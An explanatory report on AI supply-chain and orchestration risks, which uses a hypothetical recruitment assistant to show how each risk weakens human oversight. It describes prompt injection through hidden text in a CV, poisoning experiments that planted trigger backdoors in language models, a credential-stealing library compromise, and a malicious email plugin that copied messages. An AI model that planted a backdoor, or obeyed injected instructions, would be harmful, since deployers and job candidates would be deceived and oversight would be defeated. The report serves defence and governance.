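# Mapping AI supply-chain and orchestration risks to human oversight duties in generative AI deployments

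## What a deployed generative AI system is made of and who supervises it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Most versions used by businesses are built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets people use it for summarising, scoring, drafting and planning. Few organisations train their own model. Most rent access to somebody else's, or buy a product that already contains one, and connect it to their own records and mailboxes. People in the organisation are still expected by law and good practice to supervise the resulting system. Human oversight usually means the arrangements that let them understand, monitor, override and stop it.

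A generative AI system is harder to supervise because it contains more than a model. According to *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026), once developers began asking models to fetch fresh data, update records or run analyses, the model became one part of a loop that also contains search, code execution, external memory, planning and monitoring. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes the model as an outside service that the product calls through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Developers can replace the model without changing the coordinating software or the tools, but this may cause problems, since a prompt that works well on a large cloud model can give unpredictable results on a compact one.

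It is often hard to find out what a product contains. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, gathered 3,859 LLM applications from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and applications, and found that 42.8% of the models relied on other models. Only 2,008 of the applications identified the model they used, and 308 mentioned a dataset. Public projects on Hugging Face are a poor sample of what companies buy, so these percentages may not apply to commercial products. Commercial products probably have similar gaps in labelling, though, since vendors have less reason to publish their components.

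### A retailer and its recruitment assistant

In this hypothetical example, a retailer buys a recruitment assistant from a software vendor. The assistant uses a model that a third company made and provides through an API. Three plugins (connectors that let a model fetch data or act in another program) link the assistant to the retailer's applicant database, email and calendar. The assistant handles 400 applications a day, and each leads to three tool actions, for a total of 1,200 actions a day. The three actions are usually a new score in the database, an email to the candidate and a calendar entry for a recruiter.

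Later the retailer's own IT staff add a fourth company's CV-enrichment plugin, which looks up further information about a candidate and puts it in the file. The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, although the National Law Review reports that the strict rules for such uses apply only from 2 December 2027.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a candidate applies for a job as a store manager. A recruiter opens the application in the assistant's interface, the screen for typing requests and reading results, and asks for an assessment. The recruiter usually sees no other part of the system.

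Before the request reaches the model, the software puts a system prompt in front of it, containing the vendor's standing instructions on the assistant's task, tone and limits. According to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), developers shape the behaviour of most LLM agents (LLMs that plan steps and use tools) by supplying instructions, examples and context, without changing the model's internal parameters. A vendor can therefore change how the assistant treats every candidate by editing the system prompt.

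The orchestration layer is the software that determines which model runs, what text it receives, which plugins it may call and in what order. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses the word "harness" for roughly the same thing. The model proposes the next step, and the harness controls what the model sees, what it can do, what the system stores between steps and how the system catches errors.

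Designs differ in how much the developer fixes in advance. In a workflow, the developer sets the sequence of steps, which may include branches. In a router design, one component assigns each request to one of several predefined tasks. In an orchestrator-worker design, a model decides how many further model calls the task needs, so nobody can know the full sequence of steps until the system has run them. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that the less predictable designs, orchestrator-worker and router systems, were the most common kinds in use on one platform that researchers have studied.

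The hosted model runs on servers outside the retailer's control. It receives the assembled text and returns more text, such as a score with reasons or a request to use a plugin. The retailer may never have dealt with the model company.

The model's input includes retrieved documents: the job description, the hiring policy and the candidate's CV. The CV poses a particular risk because the candidate wrote it and wants the job. Prompt injection occurs when a document, web page or tool output contains text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. A CV might, for example, contain hidden text that leads the model to recommend the candidate regardless of the vendor's instructions.

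David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, used much the same example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* and warned in December 2025 that developers may never remove the weakness completely. An LLM has no built-in division between instructions and data. It receives both as one run of text and predicts the next piece.

If the model's reply includes a plugin request, the orchestration layer makes the call, and the system acts on the outside world. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that every such call has a real effect that may be irreversible, and that the plugin's output typically enters the model's context with no indication of how far to trust it. The enrichment plugin's findings would appear in the same text as the vendor's instructions. The loop repeats until the score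 is in the database, the entry is in the calendar and the candidate has an email.

Control over these layers is scattered. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Layer | Who usually supplies it | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interface | The product's vendor | The vendor, in any update |
| System prompt | The vendor; some products let the customer add to it | The vendor, and the customer for its own additions |
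| Orchestration layer | The vendor, often on top of another firm's framework | The vendor, and the framework's maker through new versions |
| Hosted model | A model company | The model company; the vendor can also switch models |
| Retrieved documents | The using organisation, and outsiders such as job candidates | Whoever writes or edits the documents |
| Plugins | The vendor, the organisation's IT staff or other companies | The plugin's maker, and whoever administers the connection |
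| Action in the outside world | The database, email and calendar services the organisation uses | The organisation's administrators, through permissions, and the services' operators |

In nearly every row, somebody outside the retailer can make a change on a day of their own choosing.

### Provider, deployer and supplier

Two of the names for these parties, "provider" and "deployer", come from the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm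 Osborne Clarke, shows both definitions unchanged. "Supplier" is not separately defined in the *Article 3* list, but it is a convenient word for any outside party whose model, software, data, plugin or service forms part of the system.

On the simplest reading, the vendor is the provider of the recruitment assistant and the retailer is its deployer. The model company and the enrichment company are suppliers, and the vendor is also a supplier to the retailer. The labels depend on what a company does, so one company can hold two of them. Separate legal tests determine whether the extra plugin changes the retailer's position.

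Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a deployer sets up, runs and reviews a system within a longer period in which the provider remains responsible for updates. The retailer is therefore supervising a system that its vendor is still changing.

### Approving, monitoring and organisational oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity. An organisation has to assign particular people to watch the system and intervene, train them for that job, and judge the result by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. A supervisor is a person the deployer has assigned to that job.

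The usual terms for what supervisors do are of little help. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. Baum and Laux object that computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

Their replacement classifies the person's role by cause, based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the retailer's emails wait in a queue until a recruiter clicks "send", the recruiter is a gate, because no email goes out otherwise. The place where the system waits is an approval point. If the emails go out automatically while the recruiter watches a list with a stop button beside it, the recruiter is a switch. The recruiter is also a switch if each email is held for half an hour to allow a veto. This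 resembles approval, but the email still goes out if the recruiter does nothing.

A switch protects this candidate only if someone can use it before the assistant sends the email. A recruiter who reads the week's log on Friday can correct next week's emails, but not the ones candidates have already opened. Baum and Laux still class this review as a corrective role. They say the same of setting revisable limits in advance, such as a rule that the assistant may never send a rejection.

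Organisational oversight is further removed from individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from a systemic layer, where people study the system's behaviour in aggregate and redesign or retrain it, and a compliance layer, where people enforce regulations and contracts. At the retailer, an analyst might compare shortlisting rates between groups of candidates each month, and a compliance officer might press the vendor over a breach of contract. Neither could recall Tuesday's email, but the analyst's comparison might reveal that the assistant marks one group down by a few points, which a recruiter who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice.

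An approval point does not guarantee oversight. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must approve every item, and does so without judgement, is not an overseer. They also define the overseer's role as outside the chain that produces the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, defines oversight more loosely as active involvement in monitoring the system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. An attentive approver would meet this definition. It seems more useful for a retailer with a handful of recruiters, who will probably both approve decisions and oversee the system. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, and suggest that an independent person at the systemic or compliance level can provide the distance that the recruiter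 lacks.

In a checklist, the same regulator calls for more formal and fail-safe processes when the risk to people's rights is high, and allows lighter ones otherwise (EDPS, 2026).

### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably reduce a risk only if they have an available action that would avert it (causal power), know enough about the risk and the remedy (epistemic access), can choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

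Overseers' intentions depend heavily on their employer, and better plugins would not change that. The EDPS describes experiments on human resources and lending decisions by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The 1,400 professionals who took part showed no tendency to follow fair recommendations over unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

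A faulty component can deprive a working supervisor of true information, a chance to decide in time, or the power to stop or reverse an action. The second of these stands in for self-control, which here covers only time and attention, the part that a system's design can most easily take away. The abilities listed on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the AI Act's text on human oversight, overlap heavily with these three.

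Plentiful, well-presented information can still be false. The recruiter judges the Tuesday application from a score, a summary and perhaps some reasons, all of which have passed through parts that other companies run. If the enrichment plugin attaches another person's employment record to the candidate, a clear explanation of the low score makes the mistake more convincing. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily read explanation.

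The time a supervisor needs depends on the decision. In the EDPS's example, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Most recruitment decisions are of the harder kind. A recruiter with a few seconds for each of 1,200 actions can press a button but has too little time to make a real decision.

People with formal authority to override a system may be unable to exercise it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and insufficient training, and that in some places local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

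How much power a supervisor needs depends on what the system does. Sterz and colleagues think that for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough for the supervisor to be able to disregard the output and report problems to the provider. The retailer's assistant also assesses people, but it writes to them too. A recruiter can quickly correct a wrong score in the database, but the candidate will still have any rejection email the assistant has sent.

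## Listing the components and tracing what a compromised one does to oversight

The retailer can trace a wrong rejection to its cause only if it knows which components the assistant was running that day. The usual record is an AI bill of materials, a maintained list of a system's components with their versions, origins and suppliers. It builds on the older software bill of materials (SBOM). *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes an SBOM as a nested inventory, a list of ingredients in which each ingredient can have its own list. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this update with agencies from 13 other countries.

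### Fields, authors and depth

The closest thing to an agreed template for AI systems comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the national cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries. The template is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that following it could help with some obligations under the AI Act. It has seven groups of fields:

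- Metadata: who wrote the list, when, and with which software tool.
- System: the components, the producer and version of the whole product, and how data moves between the parts and to outside services.
- Models: name, version, producer, known weaknesses, the earlier model it came from, and a hash.
- Datasets: content, source, licence and sensitivity.
- Infrastructure: the software libraries and hardware that the system needs in order to run.
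- Security: the controls in place, any certifications, and links to databases of known flaws.
- Performance: security test results and operating measures such as uptime.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different string, so two people can check that they hold the same version without comparing the contents.

None of the groups has a field for the system prompt. The working group considered a field for the system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out for now, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently. The level of autonomy is probably the most useful thing such a list could tell a supervisor. The template is voluntary, so the retailer can add a column for what each component can do.

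CISA and the G7 group both distinguish an entry's author from the component's producer, so the retailer can write an entry for a plugin it did not make. In practice the vendor has to supply most of the list, because only the vendor can see inside the product. Tools can generate the library entries automatically each time the vendor builds a new release. The vendor may already have some of this information because, as CISA notes, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Whether the retailer gets to see the SBOM depends on the contract.

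Both documents call for an explicit "unknown" where the author does not know a value. This is better than a blank, which could also mean that nobody looked.

CISA wants every component to have its own SBOM, which in principle makes it possible to trace dependencies through each tier of suppliers to the last library. Ma and colleagues measured how long these chains were in the Hugging Face applications they studied by following each declared library to the libraries it needed, until they reached packages with no dependencies. The most common depth was seven layers, and the longest chain had 15. They also traced models through records of fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and found one family with 40 generations. They could link only 68 of 2,406 datasets to another dataset. Some datasets are not derived from another, but the researchers attributed most of the missing links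 to poor documentation.

A retailer cannot follow this by hand. It makes sense to trace libraries to full depth, because a tool can do it, and to write "unknown" for most training data. Models fall somewhere in between. Ma and colleagues traced 90.1% of the 109,211 models in their collection back to 161 originals, so a vendor that knows its model's immediate parent can often find the rest of the model's family. If the vendor downloads a model and runs it itself, the entry should also cover the smaller files that come with it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes tokenizers (which split text into pieces for the model) and adapters (add-on weights) among the things an attacker can tamper with.

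However deep the supply chain goes, the retailer needs a named contact at any company that can change a candidate's score, read candidates' data or send something in the retailer's name.

Six entries for the recruitment assistant might look like this, with invented details:

| Component | Producer | Version on record | Who wrote the entry | What it can do | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
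| Hosted model | Model company | Model name and release date | Vendor | Scores candidates, drafts emails, requests plugin calls | Hash, training data |
| System prompt | Vendor | Prompt 14, 2 March | Vendor, at the retailer's request | Changes how the assistant treats every candidate | Full text, which the vendor keeps confidential |
| Orchestration framework | Open-source project | 3.2.1, with hash | Vendor's build tool | Chooses each step and calls the plugins | Who maintains two of its libraries |
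| Model-access library | Open-source project | 1.9.4, with hash | Vendor's build tool | Sends text to the model company and holds the access keys | Nothing at this level |
| Email plugin | Vendor | 2.4.0, with hash | Vendor; the retailer's IT staff confirmed the permissions | Sends email as the retailer | Date of the last security test |
| CV-enrichment plugin | Enrichment company | None; a remote service at a fixed address | Retailer's IT staff | Reads candidates' names and adds text to their files | Code, data sources, dates of updates |

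The worst entry is the last one, for the component that the retailer added itself. It has no vendor to blame for that.

### What the list misses

The table lists the system prompt only because the retailer asked for it. A vendor may refuse to disclose the wording, but even a version number and a date would let the retailer's analyst see that shortlisting rates changed in the same week as the prompt.

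Plugins pose a different difficulty because their tools can change after the inventory is made. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and an assistant usually obtains the list of available tools when it connects, so a plugin that offered one tool on the day of the inventory may offer four the following week. The inventory can record where the tools come from, but a log is needed to show which tools were available to the assistant each time it connected.

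A model company can also silently alter a hosted model while keeping its name, and the retailer has no file to hash. *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, Melina Beykou's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the general point that invisible dependencies and continuously updated integrations lie outside the deployer's control. Even a complete list of components would omit any problems that arise when sound components work together, which depend on the orchestration layer.

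### Poisoned and backdoored models

Someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which made the attack look impractical against large models because they train on so much text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They designed the backdoor to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger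 appeared in its input.

One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. This second result may be more relevant to a vendor that fine-tunes a model on recruitment data from contractors, although the researchers note that the feasibility of such an attack in practice is less well studied.

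This evidence has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a commercial model, and any user would notice gibberish. The researchers also didn't have to get documents into another company's training data. In a related test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The experiments do not show that anybody has backdoored a model that scores CVs, but they undermine the belief that large models are hard to poison because of their size.

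Suppose a backdoor raised the score of any CV containing a certain phrase. The recruiter would have enough time and a working override button, but the assistant would show a falsely high score with fluent reasons attached. Testing before purchase would probably miss the backdoor because the testers would not know the trigger. In daily use, the only sign would be a CV that did not deserve its score, and a recruiter would have to read the CV to notice. The analyst's monthly comparison would help only if the phrase were fairly common.

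The main official advice on such risks is joint guidance from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The agencies recommend testing a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards, and monitoring inputs and outputs for unusual results. They also explain that a matching hash proves only that a file is the one its publisher released, so the hash will still match if someone tampered with the file before publication.

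A model can mislead a supervisor even when no one has attacked it. The agencies list low-quality and biased data alongside deliberate poisoning as supply-chain risks, and the recruiter's loss is the same in either case.

### Compromised libraries

Most library problems are more mundane than backdoors. Ma and colleagues compared the libraries in their collection with public databases of known flaws and found that 49% of the applications depended on at least one flawed library. For about 70% of those applications, a corrected version of at least one of the flawed libraries was already available. An application may contain a flawed library without ever using the faulty part, so 49% overstates how many were open to attack through these known flaws, but a lot of the risk was still avoidable.

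The same matching does not work for models and datasets, because nobody keeps an equivalent database for them. The researchers instead searched user discussions, collected about 4,400 possible reports of problems with applications, models and datasets, and kept 393 after checking them by hand.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied what developers disclose by collecting 295 security advisories mentioning LLM-related components, published by the code-sharing site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. Two of the researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100, using the ten risk categories for LLM applications from OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Supply chain was the most frequent label, appearing on 44 advisories. Excessive agency, where a model has more autonomy or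 permission than is safe, appeared on 20, and prompt injection on 18. An advisory could carry several labels, and 12 carried both supply chain and excessive agency, which is a bad combination because a compromised component does more harm when it can act.

The figure of 44 needs some care because these advisories concern packages that other developers install, so a sample of them leans towards supply-chain problems. The finding about causes seems more reliable. The underlying programming mistakes were familiar ones, such as running untrusted text as a command, and no new class of mistake peculiar to LLMs appeared among them. The advisories also have no field to show whether an LLM is involved, so the retailer's IT staff cannot filter the database for "AI problems". They have to search by component name, which requires a list of components.

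They also need a way to filter out most of the flaw reports they could read. Ma and colleagues matched 1,229 recorded flaws to the libraries in their collection alone, and 207 of those flaws were in the most severe class. Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of recorded flaws. An inventory narrows the list to flaws in components the retailer has, and the column for what each component can do helps rank them.

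A worse case is a library that someone has deliberately altered. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets software send requests to many companies' models through one interface, much like the model-access library in the retailer's table. On 24 March 2026, somebody published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python libraries. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The added code searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to an outside address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. The maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their releases.

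Anyone who installed LiteLLM in that period without specifying a version was at risk. People who had never chosen LiteLLM were also at risk, because an agent framework or an MCP plugin could install it automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe, because that image pins each library to an exact version. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) later put the reach at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These figures come from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, so they are at best a rough guide to scale.

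If this happened to the retailer's vendor, the supervisor would first lose the power to intervene. The stop button halts the assistant, but it doesn't block a stranger who has the password to the applicant database and logs in from elsewhere. That stranger could also change scores without anything looking different on the recruiter's screen, so the recruiter's information would be unreliable too. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that engineers discovered the attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed their machines. The recruiter's first sign would probably instead be an email from the vendor, or an assistant that was unavailable while the vendor replaced its keys.

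### Malicious and hijacked plugins

Postmark sends email on behalf of other companies' software. In September 2025, a plugin called postmark-mcp appeared on npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark had nothing to do with it and says it had never published an MCP plugin on npm. The impostor's plugin worked properly for 15 versions, but version 1.0.16 began sending a hidden copy of every email to an outside server.

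The security company Koi, which found the plugin, estimated that 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. The estimate starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth of them led to active use, which Koi admits is a guess. Koi also sells protection against this kind of attack. Paubox, another vendor, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the plugin disappeared from npm. Both download figures may be right, because the plugin did not exist for long, but together they are inconsistent with the months of theft that Koi's account suggests.

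An approval point would not have prevented this leak. If this plugin replaced the retailer's own email plugin, a recruiter could read a rejection, correct a sentence and click "send", and the plugin would add the hidden recipient after the click. The candidate would receive the right email, and the assistant would receive a message that it was sent successfully. The recruiter would have judged the text properly but had no way to know about the leak or stop it.

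The email logs showed a sign of the compromise, but recruiters do not look there. Postmark advised users to check these logs, and a mail administrator at the retailer could have noticed the same unfamiliar address on 400 emails a day. As Koi points out, removing the plugin from npm did not remove it from computers that already had it, so each user had to find and delete it.

An attacker can also take over a legitimate plugin. By its own count, the security firm AIR found in earlier research 925 "skills", a kind of add-on for AI agents, that had been taken over or were open to takeover through their online repositories, with 134,000 agents affected. Users will find this harder to spot than an impostor, because the plugin's name, address and history are all genuine.

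### Plugins that change after approval

*Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, dates the first upload of postmark-mcp to Monday 15 September and the malicious version to Wednesday 17 September. An IT department could have carefully reviewed and approved the plugin on the Monday, allowed automatic updates, and started leaking email two days later.

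Here the supervisor loses the chance to decide in time. Someone at the retailer made a decision about one version, but that version was soon replaced, and no one had the chance to refuse the replacement. Pinning restores that chance by keeping the old version in use until a person approves a new one, though it also means retesting legitimate updates.

Pinning a plugin to an approved version can fail if nothing checks the installed code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes this flaw in four widely used AI coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI). Organisations could review a plugin and record the exact version they had approved. The agents looked up that version during installation but never checked that the installed code matched it, so a different plugin could run under a valid approval. AIR has a commercial interest in the flaw because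 it sells a competing way to distribute plugins. A recruitment assistant is not a coding agent, but an approved version protects it only if something compares the running code with that version.

In such a case the approver had good information and enough time, but the decision had no effect. The records would show nothing wrong, because they would list the approved version. The mismatch would show up only if someone hashed the installed code and compared the result with the hash from the review. LiteLLM's maintainers did something similar after their incident. They hashed earlier releases, compared the contents with the original source code, and reported no signs of compromise in the previous 20 versions. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* adds that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the findings.

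None of this works for the retailer's CV-enrichment plugin, because it runs on the enrichment company's computers and the retailer has no code to compare. The retailer can test the plugin's behaviour, for example by looking up a few willing employees each week and checking that it still returns the right people's histories. That would catch a careless change, but not a plugin that also kept a copy of every name it received.

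### OWASP's categories and the agencies' guidance

OWASP and the national agencies cover many of the same risks but group them differently. In Shifat and colleagues' summary, OWASP's supply-chain entry for LLM applications concerns compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, while poisoning and excessive agency have separate entries. The agencies' joint guidance treats poisoning as one of several supply-chain risks. It lists "key questions" for organisations to ask about data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. One question about software is how the organisation ensures that associated libraries do not introduce further weaknesses.

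The guidance is the better document for a meeting with a vendor. It tells organisations to require and maintain an AI bill of materials as well as an SBOM, and to keep a registry of model versions they have tested and approved. It also covers problems that a list of attacks would leave out, such as a supplier's poor security habits or confusion about responsibilities.

It is weaker on plugins, which have no section of their own. The retailer would have to treat its enrichment plugin as a third-party service, where the main question is how secure the other company is. OWASP's categories also cover what the plugin has permission to do. The agencies seem aware of the gap, since they warn that LLMs and agents may raise particular concerns and refer readers to OWASP's LLM list. OWASP also publishes a list for agentic applications, and Beykou notes that supply-chain weaknesses appear on both. She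 explains that agents connect to outside tools as they work, so the pipeline is no longer fixed and its dependencies are harder to see. Because its assistant takes 1,200 actions a day, the retailer should use the agentic list too.

### Whether an inventory would have caught any of this

CISA does not expect SBOMs to resolve every supply-chain concern, and the G7 group states that an AI bill of materials is not sufficient by itself and has to connect to tools such as vulnerability scanners. These positions partly support the objection that listing components is paperwork for auditors and does not stop attackers.

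In the LiteLLM case, an inventory would have helped users check that afternoon whether they had either of the two compromised versions, perhaps inside another package. It would not have prevented the theft, since credentials could be stolen within minutes of installation. LiteLLM's incident page offered user-contributed scripts that searched build records for the compromised versions. Many teams evidently had no list to consult. A list that the vendor exported every three months would have misled users by showing an older, safe version, so the vendor's tools have to produce a new list with every build.

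An inventory might have stopped postmark-mcp, but only through its "producer" field. Someone filling in that field with care would have looked for the plugin in Postmark's own documentation and not found it. But if they were in a hurry and just wrote "Postmark", the entry would have made the impostor look respectable. Automatic matching could easily have failed too, because many scanners rely on CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known flaws, and Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) lists none for this package. Snyk published that advisory on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared.

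With a flaw like Plugin4Shell, the inventory would have looked complete but been wrong unless somebody checked it against the running code. It would also have listed a backdoored model without revealing the backdoor. In that case, the inventory would help only after a researcher exposed a faulty model and users needed to know whether their own models were derived from it.

The manager is right about the spreadsheet. A list that software keeps current and people consult is worth more, mostly because it shortens the time between an announcement and a response. It can also help supervisors identify which past decisions to reopen. Suppose the enrichment company admits that its plugin has been confusing people who share a name for the last seven days. If the retailer's inventory shows when the plugin was connected and the company can date the fault, recruiters have at most 2,800 applications to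 recheck. Without those dates, they would have to doubt every score since the plugin was connected.

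## Assessing what the orchestration layer hides from the people in charge

The assistant can leak a candidate's data or reject the wrong person even if the retailer's inventory is complete and current, its plugins are genuine, nobody has tampered with the model, and every component works as its seller promised. The orchestration layer joins the components in combinations that none of their makers tested, and the recruiter usually sees only the end result.

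### Permissions that are harmless one at a time

The retailer's IT staff approved three abilities separately. The database plugin reads applicants' private files, the assistant takes in CVs written by strangers, and the email plugin sends messages in the retailer's name. With all three, the assistant could follow an instruction hidden in one applicant's CV and email another applicant's details. Removing either plugin would leave it with little to leak or no obvious way to leak it.

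Every component would have worked as designed, with the database plugin returning a file it had permission to read and the email plugin delivering the message it received. An administrator who reviewed the plugins one by one would find three sensible approvals. To see the problem, the administrator would have to read the inventory's whole column on what each component can do and consider what one assistant could do with all of those permissions.

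Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* raises the related privacy concern that agents continuously move data between contexts that users would normally keep separate. A recruiter would not copy one candidate's salary history into a letter to another candidate, but the model may receive the salary history and the letter as text in the same context.

Testing each part of a system alone can miss failures that arise when the parts work together. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren from the Quebec AI institute Mila, cites an experiment with two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together they produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% separately. The experiment concerned people who combine models to misuse them, so the 43% rate does not show how often this would happen in an honest business.

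### Delegation and lost context

Orchestration often means that one agent gives work to others. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) lists eight tasks it can involve: splitting work into parts, choosing an agent for each part, keeping a shared memory, settling contradictions between agents, checking output, pausing for human approval, sending easier work to cheaper models, and retrying after a failure. Any of these can affect a candidate, and a recruiter would rarely see them.

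Suppose the vendor divides the assistant into three agents. The first summarizes the candidate's file, the second scores the summary, and the third writes the email. An applicant for store manager has a two-year gap in their CV, and their cover letter explains that they spent it caring for a parent while keeping the books for a family shop. The first agent, told to produce half a page, keeps the dates and drops the explanation. The second follows its instructions and gives a low score for lack of recent experience, and the third writes a polite rejection.

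The recruiter sees a score, a summary and a reason that all agree because they come from the same shortened file, and only the original letter would reveal the mistake. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the general difficulty: lawmakers drafted the AI Act's human oversight requirement with a fairly bounded system in mind, but a chain of delegating agents produces intermediate outputs that no person sees individually.

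Some evidence suggests that agents often fail by misreading information they already have. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) collected 486 failed agent runs from two benchmarks, one of them made up of software tasks, and had people mark the critical error in each. That error occurred most often in the reasoning phase, at 60.7% in one set and 57.1% in the other. The researchers took this to suggest that failures mainly arise when agents misinterpret accumulated context. A dropped cover letter is a slightly different fault, and neither benchmark involved recruitment, but both faults would leave the recruiter with a fluent but wrong summary.

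### Speed and split records

The assistant may take its 1,200 daily actions in a short burst. If it works through the night's applications in 20 minutes, it takes one action per second. If the vendor changed the summarising agent the evening before, all 400 candidates could have their emails before the first recruiter arrives, too late for the stop button to prevent any of them.

Nugteren compares this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when a single sell order set off a chain of automated trades that temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes. No individual system malfunctioned. Hacker and Holweg accept that people may be unable to monitor agents in real time when the agents work quickly on many tasks at once. Most existing oversight therefore relies on reading logs afterwards.

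For Tuesday's application, those logs would probably be scattered like this:

| Event | Who holds the detailed record | What the retailer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first agent shortens the file | Vendor | The finished summary |
| The model returns a score | Model company, and the vendor if it keeps copies | The score |
| The enrichment plugin looks up the candidate | Enrichment company | The text added to the file |
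| The email goes out | The retailer's email service | Recipient, time and wording |

Nobody can reconstruct the sequence unless the companies share their records and label each application the same way. Hacker and Holweg also warn that logging every step of an autonomous agent may be technically difficult and require enormous storage. Storage seems a minor problem for 400 text applications a day, and the bigger obstacle is that the retailer doesn't own most of the logs.

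### The arithmetic of chained steps

Long chains also fail more often than their parts. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps fail independently, and any failure spoils the result, then a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, a five-step chain succeeds about 90.4% of the time and a 20-step chain about 66.8%. With 400 applications a day, that means roughly 38 spoiled results from the short chain and 133 from the long one. For a 20-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, the vendor would need about 99.5% reliability at every step.

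It is doubtful that the steps fail independently, because the same model probably handles most of them. A CV in an unusual format may therefore cause errors at every one of those steps, and a model update can change them all on the same day. An error can also pass from one step to another. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a failure in which one agent repeats another's incorrect claim, so that the same error appears at two steps.

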